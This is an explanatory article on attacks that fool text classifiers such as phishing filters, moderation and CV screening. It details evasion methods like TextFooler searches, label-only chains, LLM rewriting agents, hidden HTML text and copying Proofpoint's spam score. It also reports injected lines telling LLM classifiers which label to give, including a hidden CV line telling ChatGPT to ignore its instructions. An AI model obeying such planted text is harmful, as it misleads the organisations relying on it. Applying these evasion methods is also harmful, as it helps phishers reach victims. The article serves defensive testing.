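# Adversarial robustness testing of text classifiers in organisations

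## What is a text classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as phishing or legitimate, urgent or routine, toxic or acceptable. Organisations run these models on incoming email, user posts, complaints and job applications, mostly to decide which texts a person will see and which the system will block or leave at the back of the queue. The writers often know this, and some want their text to get the wrong label. Adversarial robustness testing means deliberately altering texts, before such a writer does, to measure how easily small changes make the classifier err.

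Attacks on text classifiers are older than today's language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations of attacks on spam filters to 2004.

### From a text to a score to an action

A hypothetical company receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1,000 are phishing messages that trick employees into handing over passwords or money. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) uses the same proportions as an illustration. The company has trained a small model on labelled examples of past email. The model runs on the company's own servers and checks every message before delivery.

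The filter first has to turn the email into numbers. The simpler of the two filters that Ahmed and Pourmoafi built does this with a list of up to 20,000 words and two-word phrases. For each one it records how often the term occurs in the email, and rare terms count for more. Training gives every term a weight, positive if the term is typical of phishing and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weighted counts to get a sum z and squeezes that into a score between 0 and 1:

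score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Their other filter uses DistilBERT, a small neural network that had learned general patterns of English before it was trained on phishing. Its numbers for each word depend on the surrounding words, but the calculation also ends by turning weighted sums into scores.

A classifier's score triggers an action only if it is above a decision threshold, which someone has to set. In Google's tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, two emails score 0.99 and 0.51. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 treats both as spam, but raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves only the first. Commercial products often attach several actions to one score. Microsoft Defender for Office 365 grades phishing verdicts from low to very high confidence and applies harsher actions to the more confident ones. Administrators can choose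 among four settings, the most aggressive of which treats even low-confidence verdicts as very high confidence. Microsoft warns that more aggressive settings make false positives more likely.

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. On unaltered email, the DistilBERT filter caught 98.78% of the phishing and passed 99.32% of the legitimate mail. At the company, those rates would put about 12 phishing emails in people's inboxes and about 333 legitimate ones in quarantine every day. Roughly one quarantined message in four would be harmless, because legitimate mail is so much more common than phishing. Raising the threshold would release some of the 333 but let more phishing through, and lowering it would do the reverse. Unless the scores separate the two kinds of mail perfectly, no threshold removes both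 errors, so the company has to decide which error is worse. Google's page advises against using 0.5 by default when one class is rare or one error is worse than the other.

The threshold also determines how much an attacker has to lower an email's score. In the simple filter, an email with a score of 0.99 has a sum of about 4.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the sender has to bring that sum below zero. If the company has raised the threshold to 0.95 to block less legitimate mail, the sender only has to reduce the sum by about 1.7. Raising the threshold therefore makes the filter easier to evade, even though the model is unchanged.

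### Uses, and where the classifier comes from

Email filtering is the oldest common use. Online platforms use classifiers to moderate posts, either to screen them before human review or to make the whole decision. Customer-service departments use them to route complaints and support tickets, banks and insurers to screen messages and claims for fraud or rule breaches, and recruiters to sort CVs. A newer use is checking chatbot replies before customers see them. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank that wants a classifier to check every reply and stop any that someone could read as financial advice.

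Attackers have different goals. A phisher wants a false negative, a customer who wants a routine complaint handled ahead of others needs a false positive, and a job applicant wants the label "shortlist". A model writes the chatbot's replies, so anyone who wants a bad reply to pass the check has to influence it through what they type to the chatbot.

Organisations usually get a classifier in one of three ways. They can fine-tune a small model such as DistilBERT or the larger BERT, which means training it further on their own labelled texts. They can send their texts to a vendor's service. Or they can instruct a large language model to return a label.

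The small models do very well on price and speed. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three of them with two prompted language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four English benchmarks. It scored them by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best small model scored 94.6 on news topics, and the best prompted one scored 91.4. The prompted models led on film reviews, 96.5 to 94.8. A million requests cost $5 to $33 with the small models and $192 to $2,702 with the prompted ones. The prices date from January 2026 and both language models now have successors, so the accuracy comparison in particular may not hold for current models.

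When testing a classifier, control over the model matters at least as much as cost. A company that owns its model can see the scores, freeze a version and go back to an earlier one. With a vendor's service, or a language model behind a provider's interface, the provider can change the model at any time, as Valdes Gonzalez points out, so a test result from March may no longer describe the classifier in June. The provider can also close the service. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its comment-scoring service will end on 31 December 2026, and the publishers and platforms that use it will get no direct help in moving elsewhere.

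A prompted language model is attractive because nobody has to collect thousands of examples first. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a verdict. Changing the rules requires only editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Its own systems first screen content with small, fast classifiers and pass only what these flag to the reasoning model.

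By late 2026 the distinction between these options has become less clear. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compares models on phishing email, including Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of prose. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tests three language models. One is used through an OpenAI interface that gives a probability for each label. The other two answer with an option letter, and their probabilities come from the model's most likely choices for the first piece of the answer. All of these count as text classifiers here because each picks one label from a fixed set.

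Different kinds of classifier fail in different ways, so a result for one kind is weak evidence about another. A prompted language model receives its instructions and the email together, so a sender can try adding a line that states which label is correct, whereas a word-counting filter has no instructions to override. Conversely, *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic small edits, such as swapping in synonyms, barely affect Jev.

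### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true label. *Every Character Counts* (2025) describes the attacker's goal as changing a phishing email as little as possible while getting the classifier to label it clean.

Suppose a company receives a phishing email that reads "Your parcel is waiting. Please confirm your address today." The filter gives it a score of 0.57, which is above the threshold of 0.5, and quarantines it. The sender then changes "confirm" to "check", the score drops to 0.46, and the email goes through. It still asks the employee for the same information, and any reply still goes to the thief.

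Those scores are invented, but real cases are similar. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes an attack on a classifier that looks for propaganda in news text. One sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to praise the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. The classifier labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and settled on replacing "Despite" with "Given", which changed the label to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The swap arguably changed the meaning, since "despite" and "given" are nearly opposites, but the sentence still contains the loaded phrase "the hysteria of the left" and should still be labelled propaganda.

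That quibble often comes up with text. An attacker can add noise to an image that is too faint for anyone to see, but every edit to text changes a character or a word, and enough edits change what the message says. If the sender of the parcel email removed the request for an address, the filter would correctly let it through, because the email would no longer be phishing.

Changing the input to a trained model in this way is called an evasion attack. Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning and has its own tests and defences.

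How an attacker searches for the right edit depends on what they can see. With white-box access, they can see the model's internals and calculate which words raise the score most. With black-box access, they can only submit texts and perhaps see the outputs. Scores make the search easier than labels alone, because the attacker can see from a drop from 0.57 to 0.53 that an edit is helping, while the label stays at "phishing" until the attack succeeds. The query budget, the number of texts an attacker can submit while searching, also limits the search.

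Researchers disagree about which of these is realistic. Ahmed and Pourmoafi assume a phisher who can reword the email but can't see the classifier's weights, training data or scores. Przybyła and colleagues think that assuming pure black-box access understates what attackers know, because so many organisations build on the same few published models, and that assuming full white-box access overstates it. They choose a grey-box attacker who has the scores, the general design and the training data, which is still more than someone emailing a company from outside would usually have. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for running white-box tests anyway, which is that they measure the worst case.

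### Accuracy, attack and accident

A test produces three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after the attacker tries to alter each one. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturns.

Say the company tests its filter on 1,000 phishing emails and the filter catches 980, a clean accuracy of 98%. An attack program then works on every email and gets 490 of the 980 past the filter. Accuracy under attack is 49% and the attack success rate is 50%. As long as the 20 emails that the filter missed at the start stay missed, the numbers fit together like this:

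accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The mix of emails in the test matters a great deal. On an ordinary day's mail, the filter's overall accuracy is about 99.3%. If attackers got every phishing email through, accuracy would still be 97.3%, because 98% of the mail isn't phishing. A manager who watched only that figure could miss that the filter was no longer catching any phishing.

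Ahmed and Pourmoafi offer some evidence that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Both of their filters were over 98% accurate on unaltered email, but only about 64% accurate on a set of 275 emails altered by standard attack programs. Some of the drop may come from differences between the emails themselves, because the 275 were a ready-made set from 2023, not altered copies of the emails in the clean test. Most of the errors were also false positives. The DistilBERT filter flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate emails and missed only 15 of the 163 phishing emails. The share of phishing that got through, which is what matters to a phisher, rose from about 1% to about 9%, a real weakening but a much smaller one than the 35-point fall in accuracy suggests.

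Robustness to attack also differs from robustness to accidents such as typing errors. Some researchers use "robustness" for both; Przybyła and colleagues define it as maintaining good performance on any input unlike the training data, whether rare, odd or hostile. The two need different tests because accidents are random, while attackers search for changes that work. If an email has 200 possible one-word variants and only one would get past the filter, a random error would produce that variant once in 200 times on average, but an attacker who can try all 200 will always find it. Testing with random errors therefore measures average performance over the possible changes, while testing with attacks looks for the worst case.

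The most damaging changes can involve very few words. Chandler reports that, in some applications, researchers at MIT traced almost half of all flipped labels to 0.1 per cent of a 30,000-word vocabulary, or about 30 words. Someone typing in a hurry will seldom hit on one of these by chance, so a filter can cope well with misspelt email and still fail against a sender who tries a few dozen wordings.

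## How are text classifiers fooled, and how often does it work?

Researchers have published dozens of programs that automatically search for a version of a text that a given classifier will mislabel. Most of these programs combine the same few components. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks from four components: a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints and a search method.

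### The four parts of an attack

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker wants. A phisher wants the classifier to label a message "legitimate". If a classifier has more than two labels, the attacker may want a particular one, such as "urgent" for a complaint, or may accept any wrong label. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, call the first kind of attack targeted and the second untargeted.

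The allowed changes are the edits the program can make, such as replacing a letter or swapping a word for a synonym. Constraints rule out edits that would ruin the text. Typical constraints cap the share of words changed, require a replacement to be the same part of speech, or set a minimum similarity score between the old and new text. The search method determines which edits the program tries, in what order, and how it uses the classifier's outputs.

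The filter scored the parcel email at 0.57, and the goal is a score below 0.5. The allowed changes might be synonym swaps, the constraint might be that at most one word in five changes, and the search might try every synonym of every word until one works.

Roth and colleagues point out that many attacks differ in only one part. Half of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt use the same search method, which ranks the words by influence and works down the ranking. Testers can therefore keep most of an attack and replace one part. For example, a company worried about complaints jumping the queue can reuse a phishing attack with a new goal.

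### Characters, words and sentences

The smallest edits change single characters. Roth and colleagues list typos from neighbouring keys ("axhieve"), digits in place of letters ("f4ntastic"), accented letters, a "d" in place of "cl", and characters that take up no space on the screen. People barely notice most of these. But the word-counting filter from the previous section doesn't have "passw0rd" on its list of terms, so it leaves the weight it learned for "password" out of the sum. A neural network such as DistilBERT splits an unfamiliar word into fragments from its vocabulary, and the fragments of "passw0rd" carry much less of the original meaning.

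Word-level attacks mostly replace words with synonyms, and good synonyms are hard to find. A thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence. An alternative is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. But opposites such as "fast" and "slow" also appear in similar contexts, so researchers adjust the numbers to push opposites apart. A third option is to blank out the word and have a language model fill the gap. The new word usually fits the sentence but may not mean the same thing as the original.

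Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the original text. "We're holding a delivery for you and need to know where to bring it" shares almost no words with the parcel email but serves the same purpose for the thief. There is no list of paraphrases for a program to try, so a model has to write them. Older attacks used models built for paraphrasing, while newer ones use general-purpose language models, which write far better. Other attacks keep the original text and add words before or after it.

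### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that researchers in 2026 still use as a benchmark. The attacker has black-box access to the classifier and gets a score back with every query.

The program first measures how much each word matters. It deletes the words one at a time and submits what is left:

influence of a word = score with the word − score without it

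If deleting a word flips the label, the program also adds the rise in the other label's score. It then drops common words such as "the" from the ranking. In the parcel email, suppose that deleting "confirm" lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.51, an influence of 0.06. "Address" has an influence of 0.04, "parcel" 0.02 and the other words next to nothing. (All of these scores are invented.)

The program then takes the top word, "confirm", and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in an adjusted embedding, keeping those above a minimum similarity. Suppose this yields "verify", "check", "affirm" and "confirmation". The program discards "confirmation" because it is a noun. It puts each of the other words into the email and has a separate model compare the full new text with the original. "Please affirm your address" falls below the minimum similarity, so the program rejects "affirm" as well.

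Two candidates remain, and the program submits both. "Verify" raises the score to 0.61, because real phishers use it so often. "Check" lowers it to 0.46, which is below the threshold, so the program stops. If several candidates had flipped the label, it would have chosen the one closest in meaning to the original. If none had, it would have kept the one that lowered the score most and moved on to "address". The attack fails if the program runs out of words before the label flips. This attack took 12 queries: one for the original email, nine for the deletions and two for the candidates.

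Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, then a leading model, on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics, an attack success rate of about 87% in both cases. The program changed 17% of the words in the reviews, using 166 queries per text, and 22% of the words in the news items, using 357. Long film reviews, which averaged 215 words, took 1,134 queries each, but the program had to change only 6% of the words, since longer texts give the attacker more places to look for a weak spot.

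Success also depended on which way the label had to change. On a dataset of real and fake news, the program easily got real articles labelled fake, but getting fake articles labelled real was much harder. Similarly, the altered emails in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's test caused far more false alarms than missed phishing. A phisher needs a malicious email to be labelled legitimate, which is the harder change, so an average over both directions can make a filter look worse against phishing than it is.

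Published success rates also depend on how strictly researchers constrain the attack. When Jin and colleagues removed the comparison of whole sentences, accuracy on the short reviews fell further, to 6.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries. The altered text was also worse English, with "very expressive" animated faces becoming "very diction". A flipped label does not show whether people would accept the altered text.

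### With scores, with labels only, and with ten tries

TextFooler makes one change at a time and never reverses an earlier one, so it can get stuck. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used an evolutionary search instead. Their program, GAversary, keeps a population of altered versions of the text and uses the classifier to score each one. It then picks pairs of parents, favouring versions that are close to flipping the label. Each child takes a random mix of its parents' word replacements, and mutation adds another replacement at a random position. To choose the new word, the program finds words that fit the four words on either side, then picks the one that moves the score furthest towards a different label.

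On short film reviews, the GAversary attack cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while two older attacks, BAE and A2T, cut it to 36.5% and 59.8%. But GAversary changed more of the words (21%, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T) and used more queries per text (133, compared with 63 and 18). It cut a simpler neural network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. GAversary was much less effective on news topics, where BERT's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 73.2%, an attack success rate of 23%, after changes to 12% of the words and 218 queries per text.

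Singh and colleagues compared GAversary only with BAE and A2T. TextFooler's 2019 figures for the same type of model are lower than GAversary's on both datasets. The two studies used different copies of BERT and different constraints, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no sign that attackers who can see scores have become much more effective since 2019. All three programs in the 2026 study also replaced names and abbreviations, such as changing Melbourne to other Australian cities. Such changes may not matter in a film review, but a phishing email that names the wrong bank won't fool a customer.

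Outsiders often see only the classifier's label, not its scores. A common attack in that case makes many replacements at once until the label flips, then undoes as many as it can while the label stays flipped. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, noticed that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts, so they chained three of them together. Each attack starts from the original text and uses whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. A result counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and passes a strict similarity check.

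Against DistilBERT, the chain flipped 45% of the correctly labelled short film reviews, 37% of the news items, 61% of the Yahoo texts and 75% of the Yelp reviews. The best single attack came within six percentage points of the chain on every dataset, so chaining helped only a little. The more important result for a company is that hiding the scores doesn't protect a classifier from someone with 1,000 tries per message. The next section discusses whether real senders get anywhere near that many.

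*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on automated fact-checkers, which look up evidence for a political claim and then label it true or false. The attack uses two agents built on the language model GPT-4o. One rewrites the text. If the rewrite fails, the other reads the record of earlier attempts and writes new instructions. The agents had ten tries and received only a yes or no after each.

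The attack succeeded on 20%, 30% and 40% of claims against three modern fact-checkers, and on 97% against an old one that matches keywords. Without the second agent, it still succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims against the modern systems, so most of the effect came from the rewriting. The attack cost 30 to 50 cents per claim. Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, were harder to read, and had many hedges such as "might" and "reportedly".

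TextFooler and three other programs of its generation had success rates of at most 3.9% against the same modern systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison puts the older programs at a disadvantage, because they need scores that the fact-checkers don't provide. The researchers had to run them on a stand-in model and submit the results to the real target. The hedges are also a problem, because a claim that something "reportedly" happened is weaker than a claim that it happened, and GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the final check that the meaning had survived. The method may well work against phishing filters too, since a phisher has even more freedom to reword an email that only has to get the employee to click. But the percentages don't apply to those filters, because fact-checkers depend on the evidence they retrieve.

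Attacks that use stand-in models can still work, however. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a method that uses several stand-in models at once to build its altered texts, and reports higher success rates against commercial classification services than earlier attacks of this type.

### Classifiers that people download

These experiments mostly used models that the researchers had trained or picked for the purpose. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that other people use in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*. They collected details of 45,688 text classifiers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The 20 most popular accounted for 86% of all downloads, so a weakness in one of them could affect many organisations.

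The researchers tested 20 classifiers, including, by their account, the most downloaded one and the one that developers most often fine-tune. They ran six attacks on each: two character-level attacks, two word-level attacks (one was TextFooler), one that paraphrases and one that generates altered texts with a neural network. They used 100 texts from each of four collections of film and product reviews. Success rates ranged from 30% to 78% depending on the classifier and averaged 52.7%. The two word-level attacks were the most successful.

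The range of 30% to 78% isn't comparable with the attack success rates above. Qin and colleagues counted the share of altered texts that got a wrong label, without first excluding the texts that the classifier got wrong anyway. A classifier that guessed between two labels would score 50% on this measure with no attack. Many of the 20 classifiers also weren't built for English reviews. One detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and another judges sentiment in Japanese. The range therefore reflects unsuitability for the task as well as vulnerability to attack.

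The same goes for the study's other main finding, that fine-tuning makes classifiers easier to fool. Across ten pairs of a parent model and its fine-tuned version, the attack success rate rose by an average of 12.6 points. The rise was by far the largest in two pairs. In one, a developer had turned a hate speech detector into the Spanish harassment detector, and in the other, a developer had turned a financial sentiment model into one that sorts text about environmental, social and governance issues. Both fine-tuned models would probably do worse even on unaltered English film reviews.

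For a company that fine-tunes a published model, a more useful result is that more than 70% of the texts that fooled a parent model also fooled models fine-tuned from it. An attacker who guesses which public model a filter came from could test attacks on a copy of that model without sending the company any emails.

### Why a fixed list of changes is a weak test

One experiment seems to contradict all this. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT to separate spam from legitimate text messages, using a public collection of 5,574 messages. The model labelled 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They then took a few spam messages and, in each, swapped some letters for digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), added stray spaces, and put a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time" at the end.

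Spam scores mostly stayed high after letters were replaced with digits, and no message went from spam to legitimate. The classifier had originally missed one spam message, giving it a score near 0, but the replacement raised the score to nearly 1. Digits inside words may be typical of spam.

Hummel and colleagues state that they ran no search, and this explains most of the difference. Their edits did not depend on the classifier's output. A message that begins "WINNER!! As a valued network customer" and gives a claim code has several features typical of spam, and changing "network" may not affect any that the classifier relies on. A search identifies which words affect the label, changes those, and keeps adding changes until the label flips.

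Small changes in a score can also easily mislead a tester into thinking a filter is hard to fool. In the simple filter from the previous section, an email with a score of 0.99 has a sum of about 4.6. An edit that takes 0.3 off the sum lowers the score only to 0.987, but a sender who can find 16 edits of that size will get the email below 0.5.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the search contributes by having TextFooler change the same share of words as in the full attack, but pick them at random instead of by influence. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and to 80.8% on news topics, compared with 12.5%. This test removed only part of the search, since the program still chose its synonyms carefully, but the attack lost most of its power.

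In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a single three-word phrase that, when put in front of any positive film review, would make a classifier call it negative. Their own guess, "bad bad bad", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. A search that used the model's internals found a phrase that cut it to 9%. Drawing words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11%, so even a crude search did much better than the researchers' guess. These phrases are insults, and adding one arguably changes what the review says, so the experiment is better evidence of how well searches find damaging phrases than of how robust the classifier is.

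*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tested attacks on two large language models acting as spam filters, using the same collection of text messages as Hummel and colleagues. An earlier attack that used a fixed set of edits, such as typos, synonyms and blind paraphrasing, changed the classification of 0% of the messages for one model and 1% for the other. Attacks that adapted to the filter's answers changed between 25% and 74%.

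### Are large language models harder to fool?

The two models in that study, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, were prompted but not trained for the task. In the more elaborate of the two adaptive attacks, one language model explains why the message looks like spam, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still close enough. The process repeats up to eight times, and the attacker sees only the classifier's label. The attack flipped GPT-4o's label on 52% of the messages, at about 7 cents each, and Llama's on 64%.

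A simpler version, in which one model both explains and rewrites, flipped the labels of 25% and 74% of the messages. The 74% is too high because Llama also checked whether the meaning was preserved, and it often accepted a short fragment as equivalent to the whole message. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the checking, the elaborate attack flipped 53% of the messages for Llama.

Sultana and colleagues also added a line to the text messages telling the model what to answer. This changed Llama's label for 38% of the messages and GPT-4o's for none. GPT-4o is trained to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in the message. A better-trained model can therefore largely resist this trick and still mislabel half of the spam after it is carefully rewritten.

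That study didn't include a small classifier for comparison. Chen and colleagues ran their label-only chain against a small classifier, DistilBERT, and against Qwen2.5, an open language model they used both with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates.

| Classifier | Short film reviews | News topics | Yahoo texts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
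| Qwen2.5, prompt only | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |

Neither kind of classifier was consistently better. The prompted model did much better than DistilBERT on Yelp reviews and much worse on news topics. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5's results were fairly close to DistilBERT's on every dataset except Yelp.

Which classifier looks more robust can depend on the attack. On Yelp reviews, HQAAttack flipped 74% of DistilBERT's labels but only 16% of the prompted language model's, while LimeAttack flipped 19% of DistilBERT's and 38% of the prompted model's. A company that compared the two classifiers using only one of these attacks would choose the one more vulnerable to the other attack.

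Larger models are not necessarily harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues added two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to their tests on misinformation. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training; BERT has about 110 million.) The larger models were generally more accurate on unaltered text, but BERT was harder to fool than either version of Gemma on three of the four tasks, which were spotting propaganda, checking facts and detecting rumours. Gemma was harder to fool only on identifying heavily partisan news.

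In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), Przybyła and colleagues ranked attacks by a score that multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the label flipped, how similar the altered text is to the original in meaning, and how similar it is in spelling. On fact-checking, the best attack on the larger Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. The researchers suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where people have a reason to cheat.

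*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of size more systematically. The researchers fine-tuned models from two families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, and attacked them by adding a short string of text, usually gibberish, to the end of each input. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam email, the attack became more successful in that family as size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, while in the other family size made no clear difference. All of these models were at least 98% accurate on unaltered spam data, so that accuracy did not show which ones would resist the attack. The filters that AI companies use to screen out harmful requests are also text classifiers and have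 the same weakness.

All the language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well correctly classify rewrites that fooled GPT-4o. But attackers can use the same models to write better rewrites, and none of these studies tests the newer models against them. The commercial model Jev resisted classic small edits, which fits what Sultana and colleagues found with edits fixed in advance, but doesn't show how well Jev would resist adaptive rewriting. A company that replaces its DistilBERT filter with a prompted language model can expect typos and clumsy synonyms to stop working, but it can't assume the new filter will catch a phishing email that has been completely rewritten.

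Howe and colleagues also varied how much computing power the attacker used. The attack success rate rose smoothly with computing power against models of every size, including those already trained on adversarial examples. A low success rate may therefore mean that the classifier is robust, or just that the tester stopped early.

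## Do attackers target deployed text classifiers?

People attack the classifiers that organisations rely on, and spammers did so long before anyone published an attack on BERT. Most documented attacks are far cruder than the search programs that researchers test. Microsoft's account of a recent phishing campaign (2026) lists invisible spaces and lookalike letters among the tricks that defenders have seen for years.

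### Hidden text in email

Senders can also hide characters or whole words from the recipient. Most email uses HTML, the language of web pages, which lets a sender include text that doesn't appear on the screen, for example by setting its width to zero. In January 2025 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported a rise in such emails in the second half of 2024. One phishing email that posed as the bank Wells Fargo had hidden characters between the letters of the bank's name, so recipients saw only the name but a program reading the HTML got a jumble. Another email, which posed as the retailer Harbor Freight, was plainly in English but contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's filter recorded its language as French. This fooled one component of the filter, but Talos doesn't say whether the email got through as a result.

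These senders probably knew very little about the filters. In a second report, covering March 2024 to July 2025, Cisco Talos assumes that they guess how the filters work. Senders who suspect that a filter looks for keywords break up the keywords, and those who suspect that it looks at HTML tags add many useless tags. This takes little effort because the same few lines of code work in every copy of the email. Analysts can find the hidden text by comparing an email's code with what appears on the screen, but they can't treat all hidden text as hostile, because legitimate marketing emails often contain separate layouts for phones and computers and hide the one the recipient doesn't need.

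Hidden text can mislead language models too. When Talos gave the code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the model correctly classified the email as a request for action. After Talos added a short piece of hidden text, the model classified the same email as an attempt to schedule a meeting. Talos ran this demonstration itself on a single email and doesn't claim to have caught a sender targeting a language model.

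Microsoft describes a much larger campaign. On 8 February 2026, about 21,000 emails contained a rare kind of invisible character, and the next day more than 1.3 million did. Senders had used these characters to split words such as "funding" in fake offers of business loans. The volume peaked at 2.37 million emails on 26 February, dropped almost to nothing every weekend, and declined sharply after 15 May. Microsoft found the campaign partly by luck, using a detector it had built to find the same characters in hidden instructions to AI assistants.

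The invisible characters achieved little, according to Microsoft's figures. Other checks that didn't rely on them, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the emails. If that rate held on the peak day, up to 23,700 emails still got past those checks. The figures cover only Microsoft's own product. The characters also made the emails easier to spot, since legitimate mail almost never contains them except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. The campaign began months before the senders added the characters and continued after they dropped them.

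### Copying Proofpoint's spam score

Nothing suggests that any of those senders measured the filter they were trying to get past. Two security researchers, Pearce and Landers (2019), did this with the filter run by Proofpoint, a company that filters email for other businesses. After presenting their work at a hacker conference, they published *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, which includes code for copying the company's scoring model.

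Proofpoint's product wrote spam scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that recipients rarely look at. Some companies' mail servers returned emails sent to nonexistent addresses with these headers attached, so an outsider could learn how the filter had scored a text. Pearce and Landers collected scored emails and trained a small neural network to predict one of the scores from the words. They used this copy to find out which words affected the score. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from the security organisation MITRE, gives "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" as examples of words that scored well and "software", "99" and "unsub" as ones that scored badly. With this knowledge, the researchers wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

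This is the documented case closest to the attacks with stand-in models in the research literature, and it took much more skill than hiding text. How well it worked is disputed. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the live system did not detect the emails. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint objects that the copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most of its customers ran a second spam engine that adapted to each recipient. It rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. A vendor has an interest in playing down a vulnerability, but the official record, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), is also cautious. It confirms that an attacker could get preferable scores but describes the delivery of malicious email only as the goal.

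The attack became known because the people behind it gave a talk, whereas a criminal would have had good reason to keep it secret. Customers could easily stop the leak by rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reached the server that returned it, or by no longer adding the scores to headers. The company with its own phishing filter should check for the same leak, because returned messages that contain a score of 0.57 would give anyone willing to send enough emails the feedback that TextFooler needs.

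### Coded spelling and hidden lines in CVs

People who post online also disguise words, for example by writing "unalive" for "kill" when they expect a platform to suppress the ordinary word. They usually know only whether a post stayed up and how many people saw it, but they can share what they learn. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner who had watched users try different comments to see which ones triggered the abuse and spam models, then pass on the results to help others get past them. This is a black-box search done by hand, and the number of possible queries grows with the number of people taking part. Disguising a word is not always an attack. Someone who writes "unalive" in a post about a bereavement is trying to avoid a false positive, and if the post stays up, the classifier has labelled it correctly.

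Job applicants get less feedback than that, but many still try to trick AI screening. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes a CV with a line in white type that told ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The recruiter noticed the line only because he had changed all the text to black. The applicant had found the idea on TikTok and used it immediately.

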